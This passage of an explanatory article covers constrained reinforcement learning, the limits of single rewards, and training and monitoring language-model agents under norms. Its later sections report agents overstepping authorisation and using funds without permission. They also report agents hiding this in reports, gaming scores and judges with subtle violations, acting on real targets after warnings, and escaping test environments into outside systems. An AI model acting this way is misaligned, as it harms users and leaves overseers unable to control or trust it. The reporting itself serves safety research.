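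- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
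- **Temporal indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

The first four are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility for each complete run, such that the better lottery always has the higher expected utility. The designer could then define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings, but this reward might depend on everything that had happened before. Temporal indifference removes that dependence. With it, the utility $u$ of a run that consists of a first step $t$ and a remainder $h$ satisfies

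$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

This is the recursion for the return, except that the discount factor may differ from step to step.

Anyone who says that a goal needs more than one reward has to name the condition of the theorem that their preferences break, and each condition looks reasonable on its own.

### Limits on an average break independence

Suppose the limit is 0.2, lottery A is "always take the road" and lottery B is "always cut". The designer prefers A because B's violation cost of 1 exceeds the limit. Now change both lotteries so that the robot takes the road on 80% of trips and follows A or B only on the rest. Under the new A, the robot still always takes the road, for a return of 9. Under the new B, it cuts on one trip in five, which meets the limit and gives a return of 9.2. The designer now prefers B, although both lotteries were mixed with taking the road in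 the same proportion.

Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal from runs of two actions. The reversal happens because the limit applies to the lottery as a whole, so adding compliant runs allows violations in others.

One could give up the limit instead of the reward hypothesis. The garden's owner, who objects to offsetting one robot's violation with another's compliance, would welcome this, but a town that limits its total monthly noise would not. Whether to give up independence or the limit may therefore depend on the norm.

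### Absolute prohibitions break continuity

Suppose the robot must never enter the garden, and it can also wait at the depot for a return of 0. The designer prefers taking the road to waiting, and prefers waiting to any policy with a chance of entering the garden. Continuity requires some mixture of "road" and "cut" to be exactly as good as waiting. No such mixture exists, because every mixture that includes "cut" is worse than waiting, and "road" by itself is better.

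With a penalty of $w$, a robot that cuts with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the road has a value of

$$9 + \varepsilon(1-w).$$

This is below 0 only if $w > 1 + 9/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the penalty must exceed 9,001, and no finite penalty works for every $\varepsilon$. Yet any penalty above 1 makes "road" the only optimal policy. A single reward function can therefore give the same best policy as an absolute prohibition but rank the policies differently.

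Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study a "Safety First" condition, which makes any lottery with a positive chance of a particular catastrophic outcome worse than every lottery with no chance of it. They build on Hausner's 1954 theorem that without continuity, lotteries still have expected utilities, but these are lists of numbers compared lexicographically. They prove that two numbers are enough for a single catastrophic outcome. The first is the probability of safety minus 1, and the second counts reward only from runs that stay safe.

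If entering the garden is the catastrophe in the blocked-road variant, "road" has the pair $(-0.1,\ 8.1)$, because nine trips in ten are safe and each safe trip is worth 9. "Cut" has $(-1,\ 0)$, and its reward of 10 is not part of the comparison.

Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that an MDP with lexicographic rewards has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state. CMDPs, by contrast, may need randomisation and may have different optimal policies for different starting distributions. They attribute this difference to the independence axiom, which only CMDPs violate, since both kinds of problem violate continuity. The theorem assumes discounting in both parts of the reward, so it does not directly cover a first part that is an undiscounted probability of safety.

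Shakerinava and colleagues concede that strict priorities suit only objectives that nobody would trade off, which may be uncommon. They also note that a simpler, single reward may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment. The penalties in the previous section rely on the environment being known and fixed, because it determines how large a penalty must be.

### Norms that link decisions in different states

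In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) let the designer specify a set of acceptable deterministic policies. They prove that some of these sets cannot be singled out by any Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current step. One of their examples has two states with two actions each, and a policy is acceptable if it chooses a different action in each state.

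A delivery robot faces the same problem if it makes one trip in the morning and one in the afternoon, each through East Lane or West Lane, and the town wants one trip per lane. Let $m_E$ and $m_W$ be the rewards for the two lanes in the morning, and $a_E$ and $a_W$ those in the afternoon, with discounting already included. Then

$$(m_E + a_W) + (m_W + a_E) = (m_E + a_E) + (m_W + a_W).$$

The left side is the total return of the two acceptable policies, and the right side is the total return of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies cannot both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones, because the left side would then be larger, and the two sides are always equal.

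Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, under which every acceptable policy must beat every unacceptable one, but the acceptable policies need not be equally good. Suppose the town allows at most one trip a day through East Lane. Three of the four policies are then acceptable, and giving a lower reward for East Lane on both trips ranks all three above the fourth. But no reward can make all three optimal without making the fourth optimal too. Any reward that meets the weaker requirement here must therefore rank some acceptable policies above others, a preference the town never expressed.

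The study tested how common such failures are by drawing 200 random sets of policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express all of the sets, and in the environments tested, the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because these problems are tiny and random, we can infer little about real norms from these shares, but the results show that failures also occur outside specially constructed cases.

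For a finite environment, a linear program can determine in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists, and find it if so. The program requires the acceptable policies to have equal returns, and higher returns than any other policy that differs from one of them in a single action. Abel and colleagues also prove that a set of acceptable policies can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them, so a robot sold in two districts might need two reward functions for the same norm.

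Bowling and colleagues object to one type of counterexample in this work, in which an acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can distinguish between the two policies, but they also produce identical runs, so it is hard to see why anyone should prefer one. This objection does not apply to the lane example, which violates temporal indifference because the robot's choice in the morning reverses which choice is better in the afternoon.

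Using several rewards removes the limitation. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a multidimensional Markov reward that characterises it. In the lane example, the designer can count the trips through each lane separately and limit each count to one. The two acceptable policies are then the only deterministic ones that meet both limits. If the limits apply to averages, a robot that tosses a coin before every trip also meets them, even though it uses the same lane for both trips on half of all days.

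### Rankings, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate study problems with several rewards and a rule for ranking policies by their expected returns. They prove that if any single reward reproduces the ranking, with the same states, actions and discount factor, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Apart from degenerate cases, no weighted sum, and therefore no such reward, can reproduce lexicographic orders, rankings by the worst of several returns, or rankings by one return subject to a limit on another.

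A policy that reaches the best achievable level satisfies a limit set at that level, but this is one of the cases they exempt as degenerate, on the grounds that no policy satisfies the limit. A limit of 0 on garden visits is an example. No single reward reproduces the ranking under this limit either, as the robot that can wait at the depot shows. Under any reward, the value of cutting through the garden with probability $\varepsilon$ approaches the value of always taking the road as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so it eventually exceeds the value of waiting.

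Their second class of problems concerns risk. Most people would rather have \$900,000 for certain than a 50% chance of \$2,000,000, although the gamble pays more on average. Economists usually model this with a concave utility function, which values each additional dollar less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that, for $\gamma \ge 0.5$, if two Markov rewards rank all individual runs in the same order, their returns differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. So no Markov reward can have, for example, the logarithm of the original return as its return.

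The last class consists of modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is the instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting state. They show that Markov rewards typically cannot express such tasks. In a known finite MDP, a designer could list every state from which return is impossible and forbid the actions that risk leading there. This turns the instruction into an ordinary prohibition, but only for that environment. If the environment changed, for example by gaining a one-way street, the designer would need a new list.

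### When only a randomised policy is optimal

Szepesvári's argument against a single reward concerns the solution of a CMDP, so it doesn't depend on how the designer ranks poor policies. Even with the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$, the ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda^* c$ has a deterministic optimal policy. That policy doesn't solve the CMDP if every solution must randomise, as in the delivery robot example, where there is a tie at $\lambda^*$. Szepesvári concludes that CMDPs cannot, in general, be rewritten as MDPs with the same states and actions.

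He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move with probability 1/3, Alice does equally well with any strategy. But Bob can gain by changing his strategy unless Alice also plays each move with probability 1/3. In a CMDP, the multiplier takes Bob's role. Many policies are optimal at $\lambda^*$, but the solution has to remain a good choice when the multiplier can change in response.

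Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, extend the point to all problems that minimise a convex function of the occupancy measure. These include CMDPs, imitating an expert and exploring an environment evenly. Suppose a robot sends a share $x$ of its trips through East Lane and the rest through West Lane, and the town wants to minimise

$$x^2 + (1-x)^2.$$

The best share for each lane is 1/2. A fixed reward for each lane either favours one lane or makes all shares equally good, so an even split is never the only optimum.

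The paper's solution is to change the reward from one round to the next. In one version, the reward for each lane is minus the slope of the objective at the average of all earlier rounds. If every trip in the first round goes through East Lane, the next rewards are −2 for East Lane and 0 for West Lane, so the robot switches. The average is then an even split and the rewards are equal, so the robot may choose either lane. If it returns to East Lane, West Lane has the higher reward in the following round, and the robot switches again. The average over rounds converges to the even split, and with suitable algorithms the error after $K$ rounds shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$. Any algorithm that solves ordinary reinforcement-learning problems can find the policy for each round. The paper's title is accurate only if "reward" includes a changing sequence of rewards. The policies solve the problem only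 on average, since each one may send every trip the same way.

Szepesvári proposes another way to use changing rewards: update the policy in small steps and adjust the multiplier much faster. In a simulation with one state and two actions, this brought the policy to the required 50% mixture. When the speeds were reversed, as in nearly all CMDP learning papers that use two speeds, the policy kept swinging between the two deterministic policies. He had not seen a complete analysis of the method, and even the successful run oscillated and converged slowly. He concludes that the reward hypothesis appears limiting for problems with constraints, but that good algorithms for a single reward are still useful for solving them.

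### How much memory restores

Many of these failures disappear if the state contains more information. In the lane example, the state can record which lane the robot took in the morning. A reward of 1 for taking the other lane in the afternoon then singles out the acceptable behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a general tool for this, the reward machine. It is a small automaton that stores just enough of the past to make a history-dependent reward Markov again, much like the automata that track violations. In the paper's mining example, the machine gives a reward of 1 for bringing gold to the marketplace and 1.1 for platinum, but nothing if the agent breaks the prescribed order or steps on a trap. The paper also extends reward machines to represent noisy rewards, which ordinary ones cannot.

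Memory also lets a reward function express concave utilities. If the state includes the return so far and the number of steps taken, the reward for each step can be the change in utility from that step, rescaled to cancel the discounting.

Bowling and colleagues use memory to handle a goal that penalises variance. In their example, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its objective is the average total reward minus three times the variance of that total. Always choosing 1 scores $1.5 - 3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, with no variance, so it scores 1. An agent that remembers the first reward can learn this policy from a reward function that gives 1 for choosing the opposite.

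Adding memory overcomes the problem for the optimal policy in this example, but not for the ranking. Under the same objective, an even chance of a total of 0 or 1 scores $0.5 - 0.75 = -0.25$, which is worse than a certain 0. Replacing half of a certain 0 with a total of 1, which is better, has made the lottery worse, so the objective violates independence however much memory is added.

A limit on the average over runs is even harder to replace with a reward function. A robot on its only trip has no earlier trips to take into account. The designer could give it a number from 1 to 5 before the trip, include that number in the state, and penalise cutting unless the number is 1. The robot would then cut on exactly one trip in five, as the CMDP requires. But the designer must already know that one in five is the right frequency, and would have to solve the CMDP again if the limit or the road changed.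 This is little better than rewarding an agent for following a policy that somebody else has computed. Including the multiplier in the state avoids this problem, but that method needs many trips, and it works because the penalty for a violation keeps changing.

The table shows what one fixed reward can do in a known finite MDP. "Exactly" means without enlarging the state, and the ranking column excludes degenerate cases.

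| Kind of constraint | Same best policies? | Same ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions, if full compliance is possible | exactly, with a large enough penalty | no |
| Strict priority of fewer discounted violations over reward | exactly, with a large enough penalty | no |
| Always being able to return to the start | exactly, once the designer has marked the states with no way back | no |
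| Norms about history, such as notifying the owner | with added memory | no |
| A fixed budget of violations in every run | with added memory | no |
| One trip through each lane | with added memory | with added memory |
| Concave utility of the return | with added memory | with added memory |
| Penalty on variance, in Bowling and colleagues' example | with added memory | no |
| Limit on an average or a probability, if only randomised policies are optimal | no, but changing rewards can meet it on average | no |
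| Even split of traffic over many trips, as a convex objective | no, but changing rewards can reach it on average | no |

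## Language-model agents as constrained decision makers

A language model produces text one token, or word fragment, at a time. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, so that some of its text runs a search, edits a file or sends a message. Suppose the delivery company uses one as a dispatcher that reads orders, looks up maps, writes to garden owners and sends out the robots. Like the robots, the dispatcher makes a sequence of decisions with uncertain outcomes, so an MDP can describe it. But it observes only part of its state, it receives its norms in prose, and another language model often judges whether it has violated them.

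### States, actions and rewards

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) treats the usual training on human preferences as a single-step MDP. The prompt is the only state, the whole response is one action, and $\gamma$ is 1. An agent acts over many steps, and its actions include tool calls, which fetch information or change the outside world.

The modeller has to decide what counts as one action. If every token is an action, a run can have many thousands of steps. *Agent Lightning* (2025) instead treats everything the language model writes in one call as a single action.

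The choice of what counts as a step affects discounting because the reward often comes only at the end. In *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025), for example, the agent typically receives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and one step per token, a reward 1,000 tokens ahead would be multiplied by about 0.00004. *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026) replaces the discounted return with the final reward alone, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to 1. Other papers, such as *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026), keep the discounted return.

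With $\gamma = 1$, returns stay finite as long as every run has a maximum length. The agent then gains nothing by postponing a violation, but the state may need to include a step count, as with other undiscounted totals.

### What the agent does not see

The dispatcher's context contains its instructions, the messages it has read and the results of its tool calls. The full state also includes anything else that affects the outcome, such as unreported roadworks or an unread email in which a garden's owner withdraws her permission. An MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

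A designer can turn a POMDP into an MDP by using the whole history as the state, because the history contains everything the agent could base a decision on. The Bellman equation then holds. But in practice the same history almost never occurs twice, so the agent needs a neural network to generalise from similar ones, and the convergence proofs for tables of values no longer apply.

The agent may not have the whole history either. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) notes that agents see only a bounded window of it. If the owner's prohibition drops out of that window, the dispatcher can no longer tell which lanes it may use.

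Hidden states also weaken the guarantees for norms, because which actions are permitted depends on the full state. Suppose a lane has a 10% chance of being private, given everything in the dispatcher's context. A shield that rules out every violation has to block the lane, and a CMDP assigns an expected violation cost of 0.1 to using it. If the dispatcher can first check the land register, it can use the lane in the 90% of cases where the lane is public and never violate the norm. This all assumes that the designer knows which hidden states are possible, and for the CMDP also how likely they are, but nobody has such a list for the open internet.

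### The penalty for departing from a reference model

The usual objective for training on human preferences is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the response and $r$ a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, explain that maximising the learned reward alone has been observed to make responses worse, and that the penalty is meant to prevent this.

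The penalty resembles a violation cost, but it measures how far the policy departs from the reference model's habits, whether or not these comply with the norms. For a single-step problem, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model sends 30% of robots through the garden, for a reward of 10, and the rest by road, for a reward of 9. With $\beta = 1$, the trained dispatcher uses the garden on 54% of trips. With $\beta = 10$, it uses the garden on 32%, and no value of $\beta$ brings the share below 30%. The penalty also applies to full compliance, since always choosing the road has a divergence of 0.36 from the reference model.

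A designer can add a violation cost to the same objective. With $\beta = 1$, a cost of about 1.54 per violation reduces the share of garden trips to 20%. The share changes smoothly with the cost, so the $\beta$ penalty also removes the tie that makes Lagrangian methods oscillate. Either term can be used without the other. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots controlled by vision-and-language models, sets $\beta$ to 0 but keeps a limit on safety cost.

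### Separate models for reward and cost

In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which applied the constrained Markov decision process to language models. They collected separate judgements of which response was more helpful and which was more harmful, and trained a reward model on the first set and a cost model on the second. They then trained the language model to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below 0. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes this training as PPO with an adjustable Lagrange multiplier.

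Costs in Safe RLHF can be negative, unlike the violation costs used so far. One response with a cost of 9 and nine with a cost of −1 meet the limit on average cost, so a model can offset a very harmful answer with harmless ones. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) presents this limit on the average as a relaxation that makes the problem feasible. It also notes that Safe RLHF must train three models, which takes a lot of memory and computation.

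A model trained to keep its average cost within a limit may still exceed it, so Chittepu and colleagues add a test on prompts held back from training. They compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost and release the model only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". For example, if the average cost on 1,000 test responses is −0.05 with a standard deviation of 1, the 95% upper bound is about 0.002, so the model fails a limit of 0. With the same average and standard deviation on 2,000 responses, the bound would be about −0.013 and the model would pass.

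To make passing the test more likely, they train the model to keep the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation within the limit. They applied the method to three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that it produced safe models with high probability, where "safe" means that the average score from the learned cost model is within the limit. The test does not protect against errors in the cost model or prompts unlike those tested.

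Later methods change the form of the limit or how the model meets it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text.

### Training agents under limits and penalties

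Many developers now train agents with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the reward of each attempt at a task with the average over a group of attempts at the same task, so it needs no separate value function. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds a cost and a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) uses this method for a simulated clinical agent, with limits on safety and diagnostic costs and a mask that removes inadmissible actions.

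Comparing attempts within a group can fail when violations are common. If all eight attempts at a task contain one violation each, they all have the same cost, so none is better than the average. The algorithm then learns nothing about compliance from that task, however large the multiplier is, because it needs at least one attempt with fewer violations than the others.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested a fixed penalty on tasks that an agent can always finish compliantly but where it earns more by breaking a rule. In one task, the agent completes computing jobs with its own resources and an outside service, and its instructions limit the number of requests to that service. The environment records every request, so no learned judge is involved. Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter model either for task reward alone or with 1 subtracted from the reward of any run with a violation.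 Each figure below comes from 48 attempts, and work is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation, under the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Runs that complete the task without a violation, under the limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under the limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done when more requests are allowed | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

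All three versions reached the minimum goal in every attempt, so completion rate alone would not have distinguished them. Training for task reward made the agent better at its work but nearly tripled its violations. The agent trained with the penalty used the outside service more when its instructions allowed it, so it had not simply learned to avoid the service.

In another task, the agent had to repair software and report on the result. Training for task reward pushed the reported score close to its maximum while the actual repairs got worse.

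Shen also varied the share of training tasks in which breaking a rule was profitable. When it was profitable in a quarter of the tasks, 18.8% of runs at an early stage contained a profitable violation, compared with 81.3% when it was profitable in every task. After 128 updates, however, the first figure had risen to 97.9%.

As in the delivery example, the penalty has to exceed what the agent can gain by breaking a rule. Shen applies the penalty once per run, regardless of the number of violations, so an agent that has already broken a rule has no further reason to comply.

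Some of the learned compliance carried over to new tasks. On 32 tasks in which the requirements for evidence changed partway through, the penalised agent completed 89.1% of runs without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained only for reward. Both agents did all the work. Shen has not tested whether training for reward increases violations as much in larger models.

*AgentLTL* (2026) checks rules about the order of tool calls, such as "call the first tool before the second", and uses the result as part of the training reward. Compliance and answer correctness both improved. A program can check such rules exactly because the log of tool calls contains all the necessary history.

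### How often agents exceed their authorisation

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models on 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases. Each task lists what counts as completing it and which actions the user did not authorise. In one case, a user asks an agent to find the cause of a programming error and lets it read a forum but not post there. The test environment does not block the unauthorised actions. Each model ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

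The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs. Of the 6,327 runs that completed the task, 1,209 (19.1%) contained an unauthorised action. Across the 24 configurations, completion rates and violation rates were uncorrelated. More reasoning barely changed the violation rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

The agents also violated their authorisation about as often when doing so caused no direct harm (20.8%) as when it did (17.9%). A cost model trained on harmfulness could miss many of these violations, since a user who asked only for suggestions can reasonably object if the agent deletes emails, even worthless ones.

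The violation rate was 14.0% in runs where the agent asked the user a question before finishing, compared with 21.6% in runs where it did not. This is a correlation, and agents may ask more often in tasks where the boundary is clear. The difference still suggests that limiting how often agents can ask carries a risk. *CAPO* (2026), a method that optimises an agent's instructions, includes such a limit, along with one on excess tool use.

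The 19.2% figure may underestimate total violations, because Zhang, Li and colleagues counted only the actions listed for each task. It also doesn't measure violations in ordinary use, since they built the tasks around situations that encourage violations.

### Permission checks on tool calls

A permission check restricts an agent to a permitted action set by examining each tool call before it runs and blocking those that the rules forbid. In *ActGov* (2026), a call runs only if the task requires that tool and the call breaks no security policy. *Agentao* (2026) adds a third outcome, asking a person for confirmation. *ToolGuardian* (2026) also considers earlier calls, so it can allow an agent to read private files or send data over the network, but not one after the other. Its rules therefore apply to a state that includes part of the history, as in a product MDP.

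Removing actions cannot raise the return of an optimal policy, but real agents don't follow optimal policies, and a check can stop them from making mistakes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that, in one case, short programs that checked tool calls raised task success because the blocked calls would have corrupted a database and made the task impossible to finish.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested such checks on a benchmark of customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer, with 1,968 trials per model. The agents had written instructions in every trial, and in some trials a program also enforced the rules. When agents tried to break a rule, enforcement improved compliance and preserved task success. Enforcement changed average running time by less than 7% and the average cost of using the models by less than 4%.

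These results apply to rules that someone has turned into a program. An airline can specify exactly which tickets are refundable. "Don't post on my behalf" is harder to program, because the same tool call may be a forum post the user forbade or a message she requested. A one-step check can also approve a call that makes a later violation unavoidable, as the one-step filter for the delivery robot can.

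### Norms in prose

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an agent's boundary by the data it may access, the tools it may use, the scope of its task and how long its permission lasts. An action scores 1 if it violates the boundary and 0 otherwise, the same as a violation cost. But the boundary depends partly on implicit professional norms, so no formula determines which actions score 1.

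Constrained reinforcement learning usually assumes that the constraint is given, for example as a cost. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) raises the problem that, in a system of several language models, the constraint may change before it reaches the learning algorithm. Suppose one agent reads "use the lane only with the owner's consent" and passes it on as "the lane is available". The next agent may then follow the norm it received and still use the lane without consent.

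### Judges that miss violations

When no program can check a norm, developers often ask another language model to read the run and decide whether it contains a violation. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relation between the measured rate $p$ and the true rate $\theta$:

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Here $q_1$ is the share of violations that the judge catches and $q_0$ the share of compliant runs that it correctly clears. Suppose the judge misses 20% of violations, independently of the run, and never raises a false alarm. A measured cost of 0.10 then corresponds to a true cost of

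$$\frac{0.10}{0.8} = 0.125.$$

To keep the true violation rate at 0.10, the designer would have to set the measured limit at 0.08. False alarms have the opposite effect because they raise the measured rate. If the judge also flagged 3% of compliant runs, a measured rate of 0.10 would imply a true rate of only about 0.091.

The judge's error rates therefore have to come from runs that people have labelled, and a high overall rate of agreement isn't enough. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that their judge agreed with a human on 97 of 100 runs. If 20 of those runs contained violations and the judge missed three, it would have caught only 85% of them.

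*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught only about 20% of the defects in the conversations of agents handling transactions. If such a judge raises no false alarms, a reported defect rate of 10% means a true rate of about 50%. The judge reported no defects in one batch, and no formula can recover the true rate from that result.

Training an agent against the judge can increase the error. Suppose that before training, 10% of runs contain an obvious violation, which the judge always catches, and another 2.5% contain a subtle one, which it never catches. The measured cost is 0.10 and the true cost is 0.125, as above. Suppose also that every violation raises the reward and that 30% of runs offer an opportunity for a subtle one. Training favours subtle violations because the algorithm penalises only the violations the judge reports. The agent can take every opportunity for a subtle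 violation and keep obvious violations at 10% of runs, so that the measured cost stays at 0.10 while the true cost rises to 0.40. The judge then catches only a quarter of the violations. This can happen even if the agent has no information about the judge, because training reinforces whatever is rewarded and not penalised.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that a correction worked out for one model applies to another only if the judge's error rates are the same for both. That assumption fails here, so the designer needs people to label a new sample from the trained agent's own runs.

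### Consequences outside the log

Even a perfect judge that computes an agent's cost from its log will miss effects the log doesn't record. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model found a significant improvement on a public benchmark for training small language models. It had been instructed to post the results only inside the company, but it also published them, as the benchmark's rules called for. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their entries, an effect the model's log would not record.

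OpenAI paused access to the model after this and other incidents. It concluded that each step of a run can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome, and it added monitoring of whole runs. It also found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs and that training could improve this.

In another case that OpenAI reported, a model needed test currency for a programming task and used funds with no monetary value from somebody else's account without permission. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, the model completed the task and didn't mention the source of the funds in its final report. OpenAI discovered the incident three months later. A judge that read only the final report would have recorded a success without a violation. In OpenAI's assessment, the model had substituted its estimate of the likely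 harm for the owner's permission.

Some incidents involved uncertainty about whether the agent was in a test. Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* reports that an unreleased Anthropic model, asked to fill in a practice version of a government form, submitted the real form when the practice version was unavailable. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 targeted a real software project during a security test. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the model's reasoning often treated real targets as simulated. But the model continued after being told that real people were involved, so missing information is at most part of the explanation. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 took the unauthorised action in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.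 Anthropic had disabled the safeguards it uses in general releases, and replays from a single point don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

The same month, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, as OpenAI documented in a technical report. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the agents acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". In September, OpenAI delayed releasing a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the company said the model had made leaps in completing tasks, but that it had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.
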